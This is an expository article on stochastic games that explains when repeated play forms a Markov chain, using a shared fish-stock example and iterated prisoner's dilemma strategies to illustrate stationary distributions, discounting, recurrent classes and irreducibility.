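# Stochastic games and stationarity: when repeated play can be analysed as a Markov chain

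## Stochastic games, Markov chains and the meanings of "stationary"

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of agents, such as people or firms, who interact repeatedly in circumstances that their own choices help to change. Each round of play begins in a state, which describes the situation at that moment. The players choose actions, and the state and actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible state in the next round. In a standard example, countries fish from a shared stock. The state is the size of the stock, each country's action is its quota, and next year's stock depends on this year's stock, the quotas and chance. A player therefore has to weigh a payoff now against the likelihood of reaching better states later.

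A Markov chain is a simpler object, a random process that moves among states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. It has no players, and its long-run behaviour can be computed with linear algebra. If the players in a stochastic game behave simply enough, the game's states form a Markov chain, and an analyst can compute the long-run payoffs with the same tools. Such behaviour is usually called "stationary", but the literature uses that word for three different things, and an argument that switches between them can go wrong.

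### The parts of the game

The standard version has finitely many states and actions. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, describes how two players play it. Both know the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Each receives a payoff that depends on the state and both actions, and the actions become public. The next state is then drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and both actions, and both players learn it. Here r(s, a, b) is a player's payoff when the state is s and the actions are a and b, and q(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′.

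A stochastic game with a single state is an ordinary repeated game, and one with a single player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning under uncertainty. Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that if every player has only one action in each state, the game reduces to a Markov chain.

Suppose two users share a stock that is either Good or Bad, and each user takes a heavy or light catch every round.

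| State | Payoff for a heavy catch | Payoff for a light catch | Chance of Good next round: both heavy | One heavy | Both light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A heavy catch always yields one more unit immediately. If both users take heavy catches, they put a Good stock at risk. A Bad stock recovers faster only if both users hold back.

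A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, after every history of states and actions. By the start of round ten, the table allows about 22.7 million such histories, counting both possible starting states, and a general strategy needs an instruction for each. A stationary strategy chooses actions using only the current state, ignoring the round number and the past. For a user of the stock, it consists of two numbers, the probability of a heavy catch in Good and the probability of a heavy catch in Bad.

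An equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium when the strategies depend only on the payoff-relevant state and remain optimal from every state onward.

In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, and a sharper notion is available. Let γ(σ, τ) be what player 1 expects to receive from player 2 when they use strategies σ and τ. The game has a value v if

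sup over σ of (inf over τ of γ(σ, τ)) = inf over τ of (sup over σ of γ(σ, τ)) = v.

The left side is the highest payoff that player 1 can guarantee, at least approximately, against any opponent, and the right side is the lowest payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. The shared-stock game is not zero-sum, since both users lose when the stock turns Bad.

### Shapley's model and the ways of counting payoffs

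The model dates from Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley treated two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, and proved that they have a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. His proof uses an equation for the value, which belongs with the methods for solving discounted games. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink later proved that equilibria in stationary strategies also exist in games with many players and payoffs that need not sum to zero.

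An endless series of payoffs may have no finite sum, so there must be some way to turn it into one number. Shapley used the plain sum of the payoffs, but gave the game a positive probability of stopping after every round, whatever the players did, so that play would end (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*, 2012). If the stopping probability is always at least s and no single payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which equals M/s.

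Shapley also observed that discounting can replace the chance of stopping. If play continues after each round with probability β, it reaches round t with probability β^(t−1). The expected sum of payoffs is therefore the same as in a game that never stops but in which each round has β times the weight of the one before. If the stopping probability varies with the state and the actions, one can set β = 1−s, where s is the smallest stopping probability, and treat any extra risk of stopping as a move to a state where the payoff is zero forever.

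The discounted payoff, on the scale of a single round, is

(1−β) × (r₁ + βr₂ + β²r₃ + …),

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the expected payoffs of successive rounds. The factor 1−β ensures that a steady payoff of 3 in every round has a discounted payoff of 3. Readers who move between papers should watch the notation. Many authors write λ for 1−β, so that very patient players have λ near 0. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call λ the discount rate, while Renault calls the same quantity the discount factor.

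Gillette's later model dropped the stopping probability, and with it the discounting. Payoffs are long-run averages per round, so no finite stretch of play affects them. However, the running average may never settle. Neyman gives an example with one decision-maker and two states, where each state follows with probability 0.5 whatever the player does. The player can collect 1 or 0 in any round. A coin toss at the start decides whether the player begins with a block of ones or a block of zeros. After that the blocks alternate, each vastly longer than all the earlier ones combined. The expected payoff is 1/2 in every round from the second on, but in any actual run the running average keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. This happens even though the states follow a simple Markov chain, because the player's strategy depends on the round number. It cannot happen with finitely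 many states and stationary strategies.

### Three things called stationary

The rules of a game are stationary when a given state and given actions lead to the same payoffs and transition probabilities in every round. In *Classification and Basic Tools*, Sorin calls the discounted model stationary in this sense, and calls models nonstationary when their transitions vary from round to round. A fishery where warming water lowers the recovery rate each year has nonstationary rules, unless the state includes the temperature.

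A strategy is stationary when it depends only on the current state. Both Sorin and Renault distinguish this from a Markov strategy, which may also depend on the round number. A user who plans to fish lightly until the last three seasons before retirement, and heavily from then on, has a Markov strategy that is not stationary.

A random process is stationary when its distribution, meaning the probability of finding it in each state, is the same in every round. Here the word describes that distribution, not the rules or anyone's behaviour. *Stationary equilibrium* can therefore mean two things. Usually it means an equilibrium in stationary strategies. But *Learning to Mitigate Epidemic Risks*, which models an epidemic as a game in a population, defines a stationary Nash equilibrium more strictly, as a strategy that is a best response together with a distribution over states that stays the same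 from one round to the next.

Neyman uses "stationary Markov chain" for a chain with the same transition probabilities in every round, whatever distribution it starts from. "Time-homogeneous" is a clearer term for that property.

Stationary rules and stationary strategies together do make play a time-homogeneous Markov chain, and the proof is short. Suppose the players use stationary strategies x and y, and that play has reached state s in some round after some history. Each player randomises independently, so the actions a and b occur together with probability x(a | s) y(b | s). Summing over all pairs of actions gives the probability that the next state is s′:

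P(s, s′) = Σ x(a | s) y(b | s) q(s′ | s, a, b).

The right-hand side does not depend on what happened before the current round, so the process is a Markov chain. It also does not depend on the round number, so the chain is time-homogeneous. These probabilities form the transition matrix P, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Averaging the payoffs in the same way gives one expected payoff r(s) for each state.

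If a player's strategy depends on the round number, or if the rules change over time, the states still form a Markov chain, but the transition matrix generally differs from round to round. If one user reacts to the other's last catch, the current state of the stock may not be enough to predict the next one, in which case the states Good and Bad no longer form a Markov chain. Adding information to the state sometimes fixes this. In repeated games with memory-one strategies, for example, players respond to the outcome of the previous round, so that outcome can serve as the state.

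For the process to be stationary, the state must also have the same distribution in every round. If μ is the distribution of the first state, written as a row of probabilities, the distribution is μP in round 2 and μP^(t−1) in round t. These are all equal exactly when μP = μ. A distribution with this property is called a stationary distribution of the chain and is usually written π. The standard model starts from a single known state, so the process is normally not stationary at the outset, even when the rules and all the strategies are.

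### The stock as a Markov chain

Let both users of the stock toss a fair coin in every round to choose between a heavy and a light catch. Their strategies are stationary. In Good, both catches are heavy with probability 0.25, so the stock stays Good with probability 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.9. A Bad stock becomes Good with probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. Each user's expected payoff is 3 in Good and 1 in Bad. The transition matrix is

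| | To Good | To Bad |
|---|---|---|
| From Good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| From Bad | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Let π(G) and π(B) be the stationary probabilities of Good and Bad. One more round must leave π(G) unchanged, so π(G) = 0.9π(G) + 0.3π(B), or 0.1π(G) = 0.3π(B). Good is therefore three times as likely as Bad, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the stationary distribution is (0.75, 0.25). Each user's average payoff per round is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5.

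If p is the probability that the stock is Good in one round, the probability in the next is 0.9p + 0.3(1−p) = 0.3 + 0.6p, so the distance from the stationary probability of 0.75 is multiplied by 0.6 each round. A stock that starts Good is Good with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.84 and 0.804 in the first four rounds, and one that starts Bad is Good with probabilities 0, 0.3, 0.48 and 0.588. Ten rounds after the start, both probabilities are within 0.005 of 0.75. The process is time-homogeneous from the first round, but it takes about ten rounds to become nearly stationary.

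If the first state had been drawn at random, with probability 0.75 for Good and 0.25 for Bad, the process would have been stationary from the start. The stock would still change state, but in each round the probability of moving from Good to Bad (0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075) would equal the probability of moving from Bad to Good (0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075), so the probability of being in each state would stay the same.

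Discounting brings the starting state back in. Let V(G) and V(B) be a user's discounted payoffs from each start, with β = 0.9. Each is a tenth of the current payoff plus nine tenths of what the user expects from the next state:

V(G) = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.9V(G) + 0.1V(B))

V(B) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.3V(G) + 0.7V(B))

The solution is V(G) = 0.12/0.046 ≈ 2.609 and V(B) = 0.1/0.046 ≈ 2.174. In Shapley's interpretation, play stops after each round with probability 0.1, so it lasts ten rounds on average. The expected total catch is then ten times these values, about 26.1 from Good and 21.7 from Bad. As β rises towards 1, the starting state matters less and both values approach the average payoff. At β = 0.99 they are about 2.512 and 2.463.

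For any number of states, the same calculation gives V = (1−β)(I − βP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix and r is the column of expected payoffs. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, writes this formula in terms of λ. Neyman's version omits the factor 1−β, which looks like a slip because Neyman's definition of the payoff includes it.

First, suppose we change the example so that a Bad stock never recovers, whatever the users do. Bad is then an absorbing state. Under the coin-tossing strategies, Good is transient, meaning that play eventually leaves it for ever. A Good stock lasts ten rounds on average, the stationary distribution is (0, 1), and the average payoff falls to 1 whichever state play starts in.

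If in addition a Good stock never declined, each state would form its own recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that play cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. The average payoff would be 3 starting from Good and 1 starting from Bad, and every mixture of the two states would be a stationary distribution. Vrieze states that each recurrent class, which he calls an "ergodic class", has exactly one stationary distribution, and that every other stationary distribution of the chain is a mixture of these. A single long-run answer that holds for every starting state therefore requires, in general, a single recurrent class.

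Even a chain with only one recurrent class may not converge to its stationary distribution. For example, a stock that alternates between Good and Bad every round has one recurrent class and one stationary distribution, (0.5, 0.5), but if it starts Good, it is Good in every odd round and Bad in every even one. Such a chain is periodic, here with period 2. The running average of payoffs still converges, to 2, but the stationary distribution does not give the probability that the stock will be Good in round 1,000, which is 0 if it starts Good.

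These properties describe a chain, so they depend on the players' strategies as well as on the game. In the original stock game, the coin-tossing users produce a chain with one recurrent class that contains both states. If both users switch to light catches whenever the stock is Good, Good becomes an absorbing state of the chain but not of the game, because two heavy catches could still move the stock out of it. The game is also not irreducible, since that would require play to be able to travel from any state to any other under every pair of stationary strategies.

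### What an analyst has to settle, in order

The first step is to define the state, which has to include everything that the payoffs, the transitions and the players' actual behaviour depend on. If one user of the stock retaliates for heavy catches, the labels "Good" and "Bad" are not enough, and a matrix built from them will give wrong predictions however carefully its entries are estimated.

Once the state is defined, determining whether the chain settles means finding its recurrent classes under the strategies in question, checking for periodicity, and working out how many rounds the starting state continues to affect play.

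The next choice is the payoff criterion. The average payoff suits an interaction with no foreseeable end and very patient players. A discounted payoff suits impatient players or a constant risk that play will stop, and it requires a specified starting state.

Whether a player gains by departing from stationary play can depend on the payoff criterion. Neyman notes that when everyone else keeps to stationary strategies, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process. Suppose one user of the stock considers departing while the other keeps tossing coins. If both toss coins forever, starting in Good rather than Bad gives a user 5 extra units of catch in total. In either state, a heavy catch gains 1 unit now but lowers the chance of Good next round by 0.2, which loses 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit later. The gain and loss cancel, so no departure raises the user's average payoff, and coin-tossing by both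 users is an equilibrium. With discounting at β = 0.9, the later loss counts for less. A user who always takes the heavy catch then gets about 2.717 from Good and 2.283 from Bad, compared with 2.609 and 2.174 from coin-tossing, so coin-tossing by both users is no longer an equilibrium.

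## Turning repeated play into a Markov chain

Suppose one user of the shared stock tosses a coin each round to choose a heavy or light catch, while the other copies the coin-tosser's previous catch. The copier's strategy is not stationary, and Good and Bad are no longer enough as the states of a Markov chain. A Good stock stays Good with probability 0.8 if the coin-tosser's last catch was heavy, and with probability 1 if it was light. A two-state matrix allows only one probability of staying Good. Fitted to a long record of play, that probability would be about 0.91, which is wrong in both cases.

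Adding the coin-tosser's last catch to the state cures the problem. The four combinations do form a Markov chain:

| From | To Good, heavy | To Good, light | To Bad, heavy | To Bad, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, heavy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good, light | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, heavy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bad, light | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

From "Good, heavy", for instance, the copier takes a heavy catch. The coin-tosser does the same with probability 0.5, and the stock then stays Good with probability 0.6, so the first entry is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Solving πP = π gives the probabilities 1/3, 5/12, 1/6 and 1/12. The stock is therefore Good in 75% of rounds, as with two coin-tossers, but a Good spell now lasts 11.25 rounds on average instead of 10.

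### What the state has to contain

The same repair works for many strategies. Let each player carry a memory, m for player 1 and n for player 2, which fixes that player's action probabilities in each state of the game. After every round a fixed rule turns the old memory into a new one, using only the old memory and what happened in that round. The triple (s, m, n) is then a Markov chain with

P((s, m, n), (s′, m′, n′)) = Σ x(a | s, m) y(b | s, n) q(s′ | s, a, b),

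where the sum covers the action pairs that change the memories to m′ and n′. As with stationary strategies, neither the round number nor the earlier history appears on the right-hand side.

The state must also contain enough information to be updated each round, which is easy to overlook. Suppose one user catches heavily whenever the other has made a heavy catch within the last three rounds. Knowing only whether such a catch occurred is enough to determine what the first user does now, but not what they will do next round, because it doesn't show when the catch will be more than three rounds old. The number of rounds since the other user's last heavy catch provides this information, and it needs only four values: one, two, three, and more than three.

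Strategies that depend on the round number are harder to handle. An analyst can include the round number in the state, but Neyman (2026) points out in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that the enlarged game then has infinitely many states. Play never returns to any of them, so they have no long-run frequencies. A repeating cycle adds only finitely many states. If a user catches heavily every fourth year, for example, the position in the cycle has four values and the enlarged stock chain has eight states.

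Recording unnecessary information in the state only makes the matrix larger. In the copying example, recording both users' last catches would give eight states where four are enough.

### The prisoner's dilemma with and without memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. An outcome such as CD lists player 1's action first.

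If each player cooperates with a fixed probability in every round, regardless of the past, the rounds are independent and the analysis needs no state. If both probabilities are 0.75, CC has probability 0.5625, CD and DC have 0.1875 each, and DD has 0.0625. By the law of large numbers, the outcomes of a long match occur in those proportions.

With memory-one strategies, the state is the previous outcome. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, p = (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), for use after CC, CD, DC and DD as seen from the player's own side. If player 1 uses p and player 2 uses q, the transition matrix, which Akin (2016) sets out in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, is

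| Last outcome | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1−q₁) | (1−p₁)q₁ | (1−p₁)(1−q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1−q₃) | (1−p₂)q₃ | (1−p₂)(1−q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1−q₂) | (1−p₃)q₂ | (1−p₃)(1−q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1−q₄) | (1−p₄)q₄ | (1−p₄)(1−q₄) |

The middle rows combine p₂ with q₃ and p₃ with q₂ because each player lists their own move first. After CD, player 1 has cooperated and player 2 has defected, so player 1 uses p₂. The same outcome is DC from player 2's side, so player 2 uses q₃.

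The matrix does not determine play in the first round, when there is no previous outcome, so a complete strategy also needs an opening move. Whether that move has a lasting effect depends on the chain's recurrent classes.

Longer memories fit the same scheme but require many more states. Two rounds have 16 possible outcomes, so a memory-two strategy needs 16 probabilities, as *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) notes. In general, n rounds have 4ⁿ possible outcomes, so a ten-round memory gives a chain with 1,048,576 states, although play can move from each state to at most four others.

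### A worked case

Suppose each player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the other cooperated in the last round and with probability 0.3 if the other defected. Each player ignores their own last action, so p = q = (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3). Such strategies are called "reactive". *Reactive Strategies* (2021), a study of their equilibria, defines them as having p₁ = p₂ and p₃ = p₄. This must be a slip for p₁ = p₃ and p₂ = p₄, because the definition as written excludes the study's own example of tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0), in which a player repeats the other's last action.

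| Last outcome | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| CD | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| DC | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DD | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

We can find the long-run rate of cooperation without using the whole matrix. If player 2 cooperates with probability d in one round, player 1 cooperates in the next with probability 0.9d + 0.3(1−d) = 0.3 + 0.6d. Both players use the same strategy, so in the long run they cooperate at the same rate c, which satisfies c = 0.3 + 0.6c. Solving this gives c = 0.75.

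To get the frequencies of the four outcomes, suppose that in some round the two players' actions are independent and each cooperates with probability 0.75. Player 1's next action depends only on player 2's last one and on fresh randomness, and player 2's next action depends only on player 1's last one. The next pair of actions is therefore independent too, again with probability 0.75 each. So the stationary distribution is 0.75² = 0.5625 for CC, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for each of CD and DC, and 0.25² = 0.0625 for DD. The average payoff is

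0.5625 × 3 + 0.1875 × 0 + 0.1875 × 5 + 0.0625 × 1 = 2.6875.

These are the same figures as for two players who cooperate independently with probability 0.75. *Reactive Strategies* shows that every pair of reactive strategies with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 has a matching memoryless pair. The order of events still differs, with spells of mutual cooperation lasting about 5.3 rounds on average between the reactive players and about 2.3 between the memoryless ones. The gains from changing strategy also differ. Permanent defection earns 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 against the memoryless player, but only 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 against the reactive one. Permanent cooperation earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 against the reactive player. Neither pair is an equilibrium, because a player who keeps the original strategy earns only 2.6875.

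For memory-one strategies, multiplying the players' individual action probabilities does not, in general, give the correct joint probabilities. Suppose both players use (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so each is likely to cooperate after they chose the same action and unlikely to after they chose differently. The stationary distribution is 0.666 for CC, 0.09 each for CD and DC, and 0.154 for DD. Each player cooperates 75.6% of the time, so assuming independence would give 0.572 for CC instead of 0.666. It would also give an average payoff of about 2.70 instead of 2.602.

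For the general case there is a formula by Press and Dyson, quoted in *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas*, that gives the payoff without first finding π. Let D(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) be the determinant of

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | v₁ |
| p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | v₂ |
| p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | v₃ |
| p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | v₄ |

Player 1's average payoff is D(3, 0, 5, 1) divided by D(1, 1, 1, 1). For the reactive pair this is −1.1008/−0.4096 = 2.6875, as before. The denominator is zero exactly when the chain has more than one recurrent class, in which case the average payoff is not uniquely determined.

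### Automata and running tallies

A finite automaton is a strategy with finitely many internal states. Each internal state prescribes an action, and the outcome of the round determines the next internal state. When two automata play each other, the pair of their internal states is the state of the chain. Automata with 4 and 6 internal states give a chain with at most 24 states, or 48 if the game itself has two states.

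The smallest interesting machines have two internal states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha write them as memory-one strategies whose four probabilities are all 0 or 1 in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (2013). There are 16 such strategies, which gives 256 possible pairings.

With more internal states, a player can react to a long history without storing it. The strategy AoN₅ cooperates only if the two players' actions matched in each of the last five rounds. Written as a memory-five strategy, it needs 1,024 entries, but it can also be played by counting consecutive matching rounds up to five, which takes only six values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) build a new strategy, CORE, on this kind of count in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*. A CORE player keeps an index that starts at 0, rises by one when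 the two actions match and falls by one when they differ, staying between 0 and a threshold. The player cooperates only when the index is at the threshold, and a mismatch there resets the index to 0 instead of lowering it by one.

The index depends on every round played, but with a threshold of 3 it has only four values. Two CORE players with the same threshold always have the same index, so four states describe the pair. If each player does the opposite of what they intended with probability 0.01, their actions match with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802 in every round. Solving the four-state chain shows that the index is at the threshold in 94.2% of rounds and that each player cooperates in 93.3%.

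A tally of past moves can grow without limit unless it is capped. The strategy HardMajority, described in *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024), defects at first and cooperates only while the opponent has cooperated more often than defected. The state has to include the opponent's number of cooperations minus their number of defections, which can be any whole number.

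Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, this excess is a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. It is still a Markov chain, but it has no stationary distribution. By the arcsine law, a standard result on coin-tossing, HardMajority has a probability of about 0.2 of cooperating in more than 90% of the rounds of a long match, and the same probability of cooperating in fewer than 10%. Playing longer does not narrow this spread. The coin-tosser earns an average of 4 per round while HardMajority cooperates and 0.5 while it defects, so the running average keeps moving between values near 4 and values near 0.5. If the opponent instead cooperates with probability 0.6, the excess grows without limit and HardMajority eventually cooperates for good. The average payoff then converges, though the excess still has no stationary distribution.

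Some strategies defined by a count need only finitely many states. Under cumulative reciprocity, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, a player defects only when the opponent's defections exceed the player's own by more than a margin Δ. Let d be this difference, starting at 0. While d is at most Δ, the player cooperates, so d stays the same or rises by one. At Δ + 1, the player defects, so d stays the same or falls by one. Therefore d stays between 0 and Δ + 1 against any opponent, and the strategy is a finite automaton. With Δ = 0, it is tit-for-tat. These bounds hold only if the player makes no mistakes, since an accidental defection can push d below 0, and further ones can lower it without limit.

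The round number matters again when players respond to average payoffs. Akin studies plans of this kind, introduced by Steven Smale in 1980, in which a player responds to both players' average payoffs so far. If the average after N rounds is s and the next payoff is S, the new average is s + (S − s)/(N + 1). A payoff of 5 raises an average of 2 to 2.6 in round 5, but only to 2.03 in round 100, so the transitions of the average alone are not time-homogeneous.

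Akin avoids this problem by using geometric bounds on the average payoffs. For example, a player might defect whenever their own average is below the opponent's and cooperate otherwise. The opponent's lead in total payoff can grow only when the player cooperates and the opponent defects, which adds 5. The player cooperates only when the opponent has no lead, so the opponent's average after N rounds exceeds the player's by at most 5/N, against any opponent. This particular plan also has a finite state. The total lead is always 5 times the difference in defections, so the plan is again tit-for-tat if it opens with cooperation.

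### Recurrent classes and time averages

Once the matrix is written down, we can find its recurrent classes by drawing an arrow from state i to state j whenever P(i, j) is positive. A recurrent class is a group of states that can all reach one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the group. The classes depend only on which entries are zero, so a probability of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.9.

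When two players both use tit-for-tat, CC leads to CC, DD leads to DD, and CD and DC lead to each other. There are three recurrent classes, with average payoffs of 3, 1 and 2.5, and the opening moves decide which one the players are in for ever. *Evolutionary processes that resolve cooperative dilemmas* identifies every memory-one strategy that has more than one recurrent class when it meets itself. They fall into five patterns, in which a dash stands for any probability:

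| Strategy | Separate recurrent classes |
|---|---|
| (1, –, –, 0) | CC; DD |
| (–, 1, 0, –) | CD; DC |
| (1, 0, 1, –) | CC; CD alternating with DC |
| (–, 0, 1, 0) | DD; CD alternating with DC |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | CC alternating with DD; CD alternating with DC |

Ten of the 16 deterministic strategies fit at least one pattern. If all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, every entry of the matrix is positive, so there is only one class.

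With several classes, the long-run result can also depend on chance. If both players use (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), mutual cooperation and mutual defection each last forever once reached. After CD, all four outcomes are equally likely in the next round, so play ends in CC or DD with probability 0.5 each. The expected long-run average payoff from CD is 2, but each match averages either 3 or 1.

With a single recurrent class, the ergodic theorem rules out such dependence. For any payoff function r on the states, it says that

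(1/N) × (r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_N)) → Σ π(s) r(s)

with probability 1, whatever the first state. To see why, pick one state in the class. Each time play returns there, the future has the same probabilities as it had the time before, so the stretches between returns are independent and statistically alike. The law of large numbers applies to these stretches, and the share of time spent in the chosen state is 1 divided by the average length of a stretch. In the reactive example DD has probability 0.0625, so 16 rounds pass on average from one mutual defection to the next.

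The argument doesn't depend on the exact round in which a return occurs, so periodic chains have time averages too. Two tit-for-tat players who open with CD alternate between CD and DC for ever, so the probability of CD in a given round never converges. Player 1's payoffs run 0, 5, 0, 5, and their average is 2.5 after an even number N of rounds and 2.5 − 2.5/N after an odd number. Neyman states the general result that for every finite transition matrix P, the average of I, P, P², …, Pᵏ⁻¹ converges to a matrix Q with an error of order 1/k. Row i of Q gives the long-run frequencies from starting state i. Every row equals π if the chain has one recurrent class, but the rows are not all equal if it has several. The error of order 1/k applies to expected payoffs, while the average in an actual match also fluctuates by chance, typically by an amount of order 1/√k.

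If the chain is periodic, repeatedly multiplying a starting distribution by P may not converge to π. Replacing P with ½I + ½P, so that the chain stays in its current state with probability at least ½ at each step, removes the periodicity without changing the stationary distribution.

### How fast the starting state loses its influence

With two coin-tossers, the shared stock's gap to 0.75 shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each round because 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 is the difference that the current state makes to the chance of Good in the next round. For larger chains Akian, Gaubert and colleagues (2023) use a coefficient due to Dobrushin in *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration*:

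δ(P) = 1 − min over i, j of Σₖ min(P(i, k), P(j, k)).

The sum measures how much two rows of the matrix overlap. From one round to the next, the difference in expected payoff between the best and the worst starting state is multiplied by at most δ(P). For the stock, the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) overlap by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so δ(P) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 again.

The coefficient can understate how fast the chain converges. In the reactive example, the rows for CC and DD overlap least, by 0.28, so δ(P) = 0.72. The rate of cooperation converges faster than this. Starting from CD, player 1 cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.3, 0.84 and 0.588 in the first four rounds. These probabilities alternate above and below 0.75 because each player responds to the other's last action, and their distance from 0.75 is multiplied by 0.36 every two rounds, an average factor of 0.6 per round. If two rows do not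 overlap at all, δ(P) is 1 and does not establish convergence, but the coefficient for P² or a higher power may still be below 1.

A chain with one recurrent class can still converge slowly. If the reactive players cooperate with probability 0.995 after cooperation and 0.005 after defection, the chain has a single recurrent class and a long-run cooperation rate of 0.5, but the influence of the first round is multiplied by 0.99 each round. It takes 459 rounds to fall to 1% of its initial size, compared with ten rounds at a factor of 0.6. The long-run frequencies would be a poor guide to play in a 50-round match.

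### Checking every strategy, not just one pair

The analysis so far describes the chain under one pair of strategies. To find an equilibrium, we must compare each player's strategy with every alternative, and switching strategies can change the chain's recurrent classes. Analysts therefore look for conditions on the game that constrain the chain's behaviour under every pair of stationary strategies.

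The strongest common condition is irreducibility, which means that every state can be reached from every other, whatever stationary strategies the players use. There are infinitely many such strategies, but it is enough to check the pure ones, which prescribe a single action in each state. If some randomised strategies violate irreducibility, there is a set C, omitting at least one state, that play cannot leave. Every combination of actions that the players choose with positive probability in C must then keep play in C. Selecting one such combination for each state in C, and any actions elsewhere, gives pure stationary strategies that also keep play in C and so violate irreducibility.

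In the stock game each user has four pure stationary strategies, which makes 16 pairs. In 12 of them at least one user takes a light catch in Good, so a Good stock stays Good forever and the game is not irreducible. But a Bad stock recovers with a probability of at least 0.2 in every round whatever the users do, so every recurrent class contains Good and there can be only one. The stock game is therefore unichain, meaning that it has exactly one recurrent class under every list of pure stationary strategies. This also holds when users randomise, because two recurrent classes under randomising strategies would imply at least two under some pure strategies.

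Definitions of an irreducible game differ. Akian and colleagues require all its states to be connected. Neyman's 2026 definition allows states that play leaves for good, provided the single recurrent class is the same under all pure stationary strategies, whereas in a unichain game that class may vary with the strategies. In the stock game, the recurrent class is Good alone for 12 strategy pairs and both states for the other four, so the game is unichain but not irreducible under either definition. For two-player zero-sum games, Akian and colleagues prove that the unichain condition is enough for the average-payoff value to be the same from every starting state.

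Either condition has to hold for the state on which the players' strategies depend. As a stochastic game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so it is trivially irreducible, but tit-for-tat is not stationary in it. Tit-for-tat becomes stationary if the state is the last outcome. This enlarged game fails even the unichain condition, because the chain has three recurrent classes when both players use tit-for-tat.

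Listing all the pure strategies soon becomes impractical. With 20 states and two actions per player in each, two players have about 1.1 trillion strategy pairs. A quicker test for irreducibility starts with the set of all states except a target state z. It deletes any state from which no combination of actions keeps play inside the set with certainty, and repeats this until no more states can be deleted. If any states remain, the players can avoid z for ever by staying among them. If none remain, play can reach z from every state under all stationary strategies. The game is irreducible exactly when the set ends up empty for every choice of z.

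If there is at least one target for which no state survives, the game is unichain, because every recurrent class must contain that target. In the stock game, Good survives when the target is Bad, but no state survives when the target is Good, so the game is unichain.

The difficult games are those in which some states survive for every target. They may still be unichain, because the recurrent class can change with the list of strategies, without any one state belonging to every such class. Tsitsiklis (2007) proved in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* that there is no efficient general test for whether a Markov decision process is unichain unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with one player, so the result also covers stochastic games.

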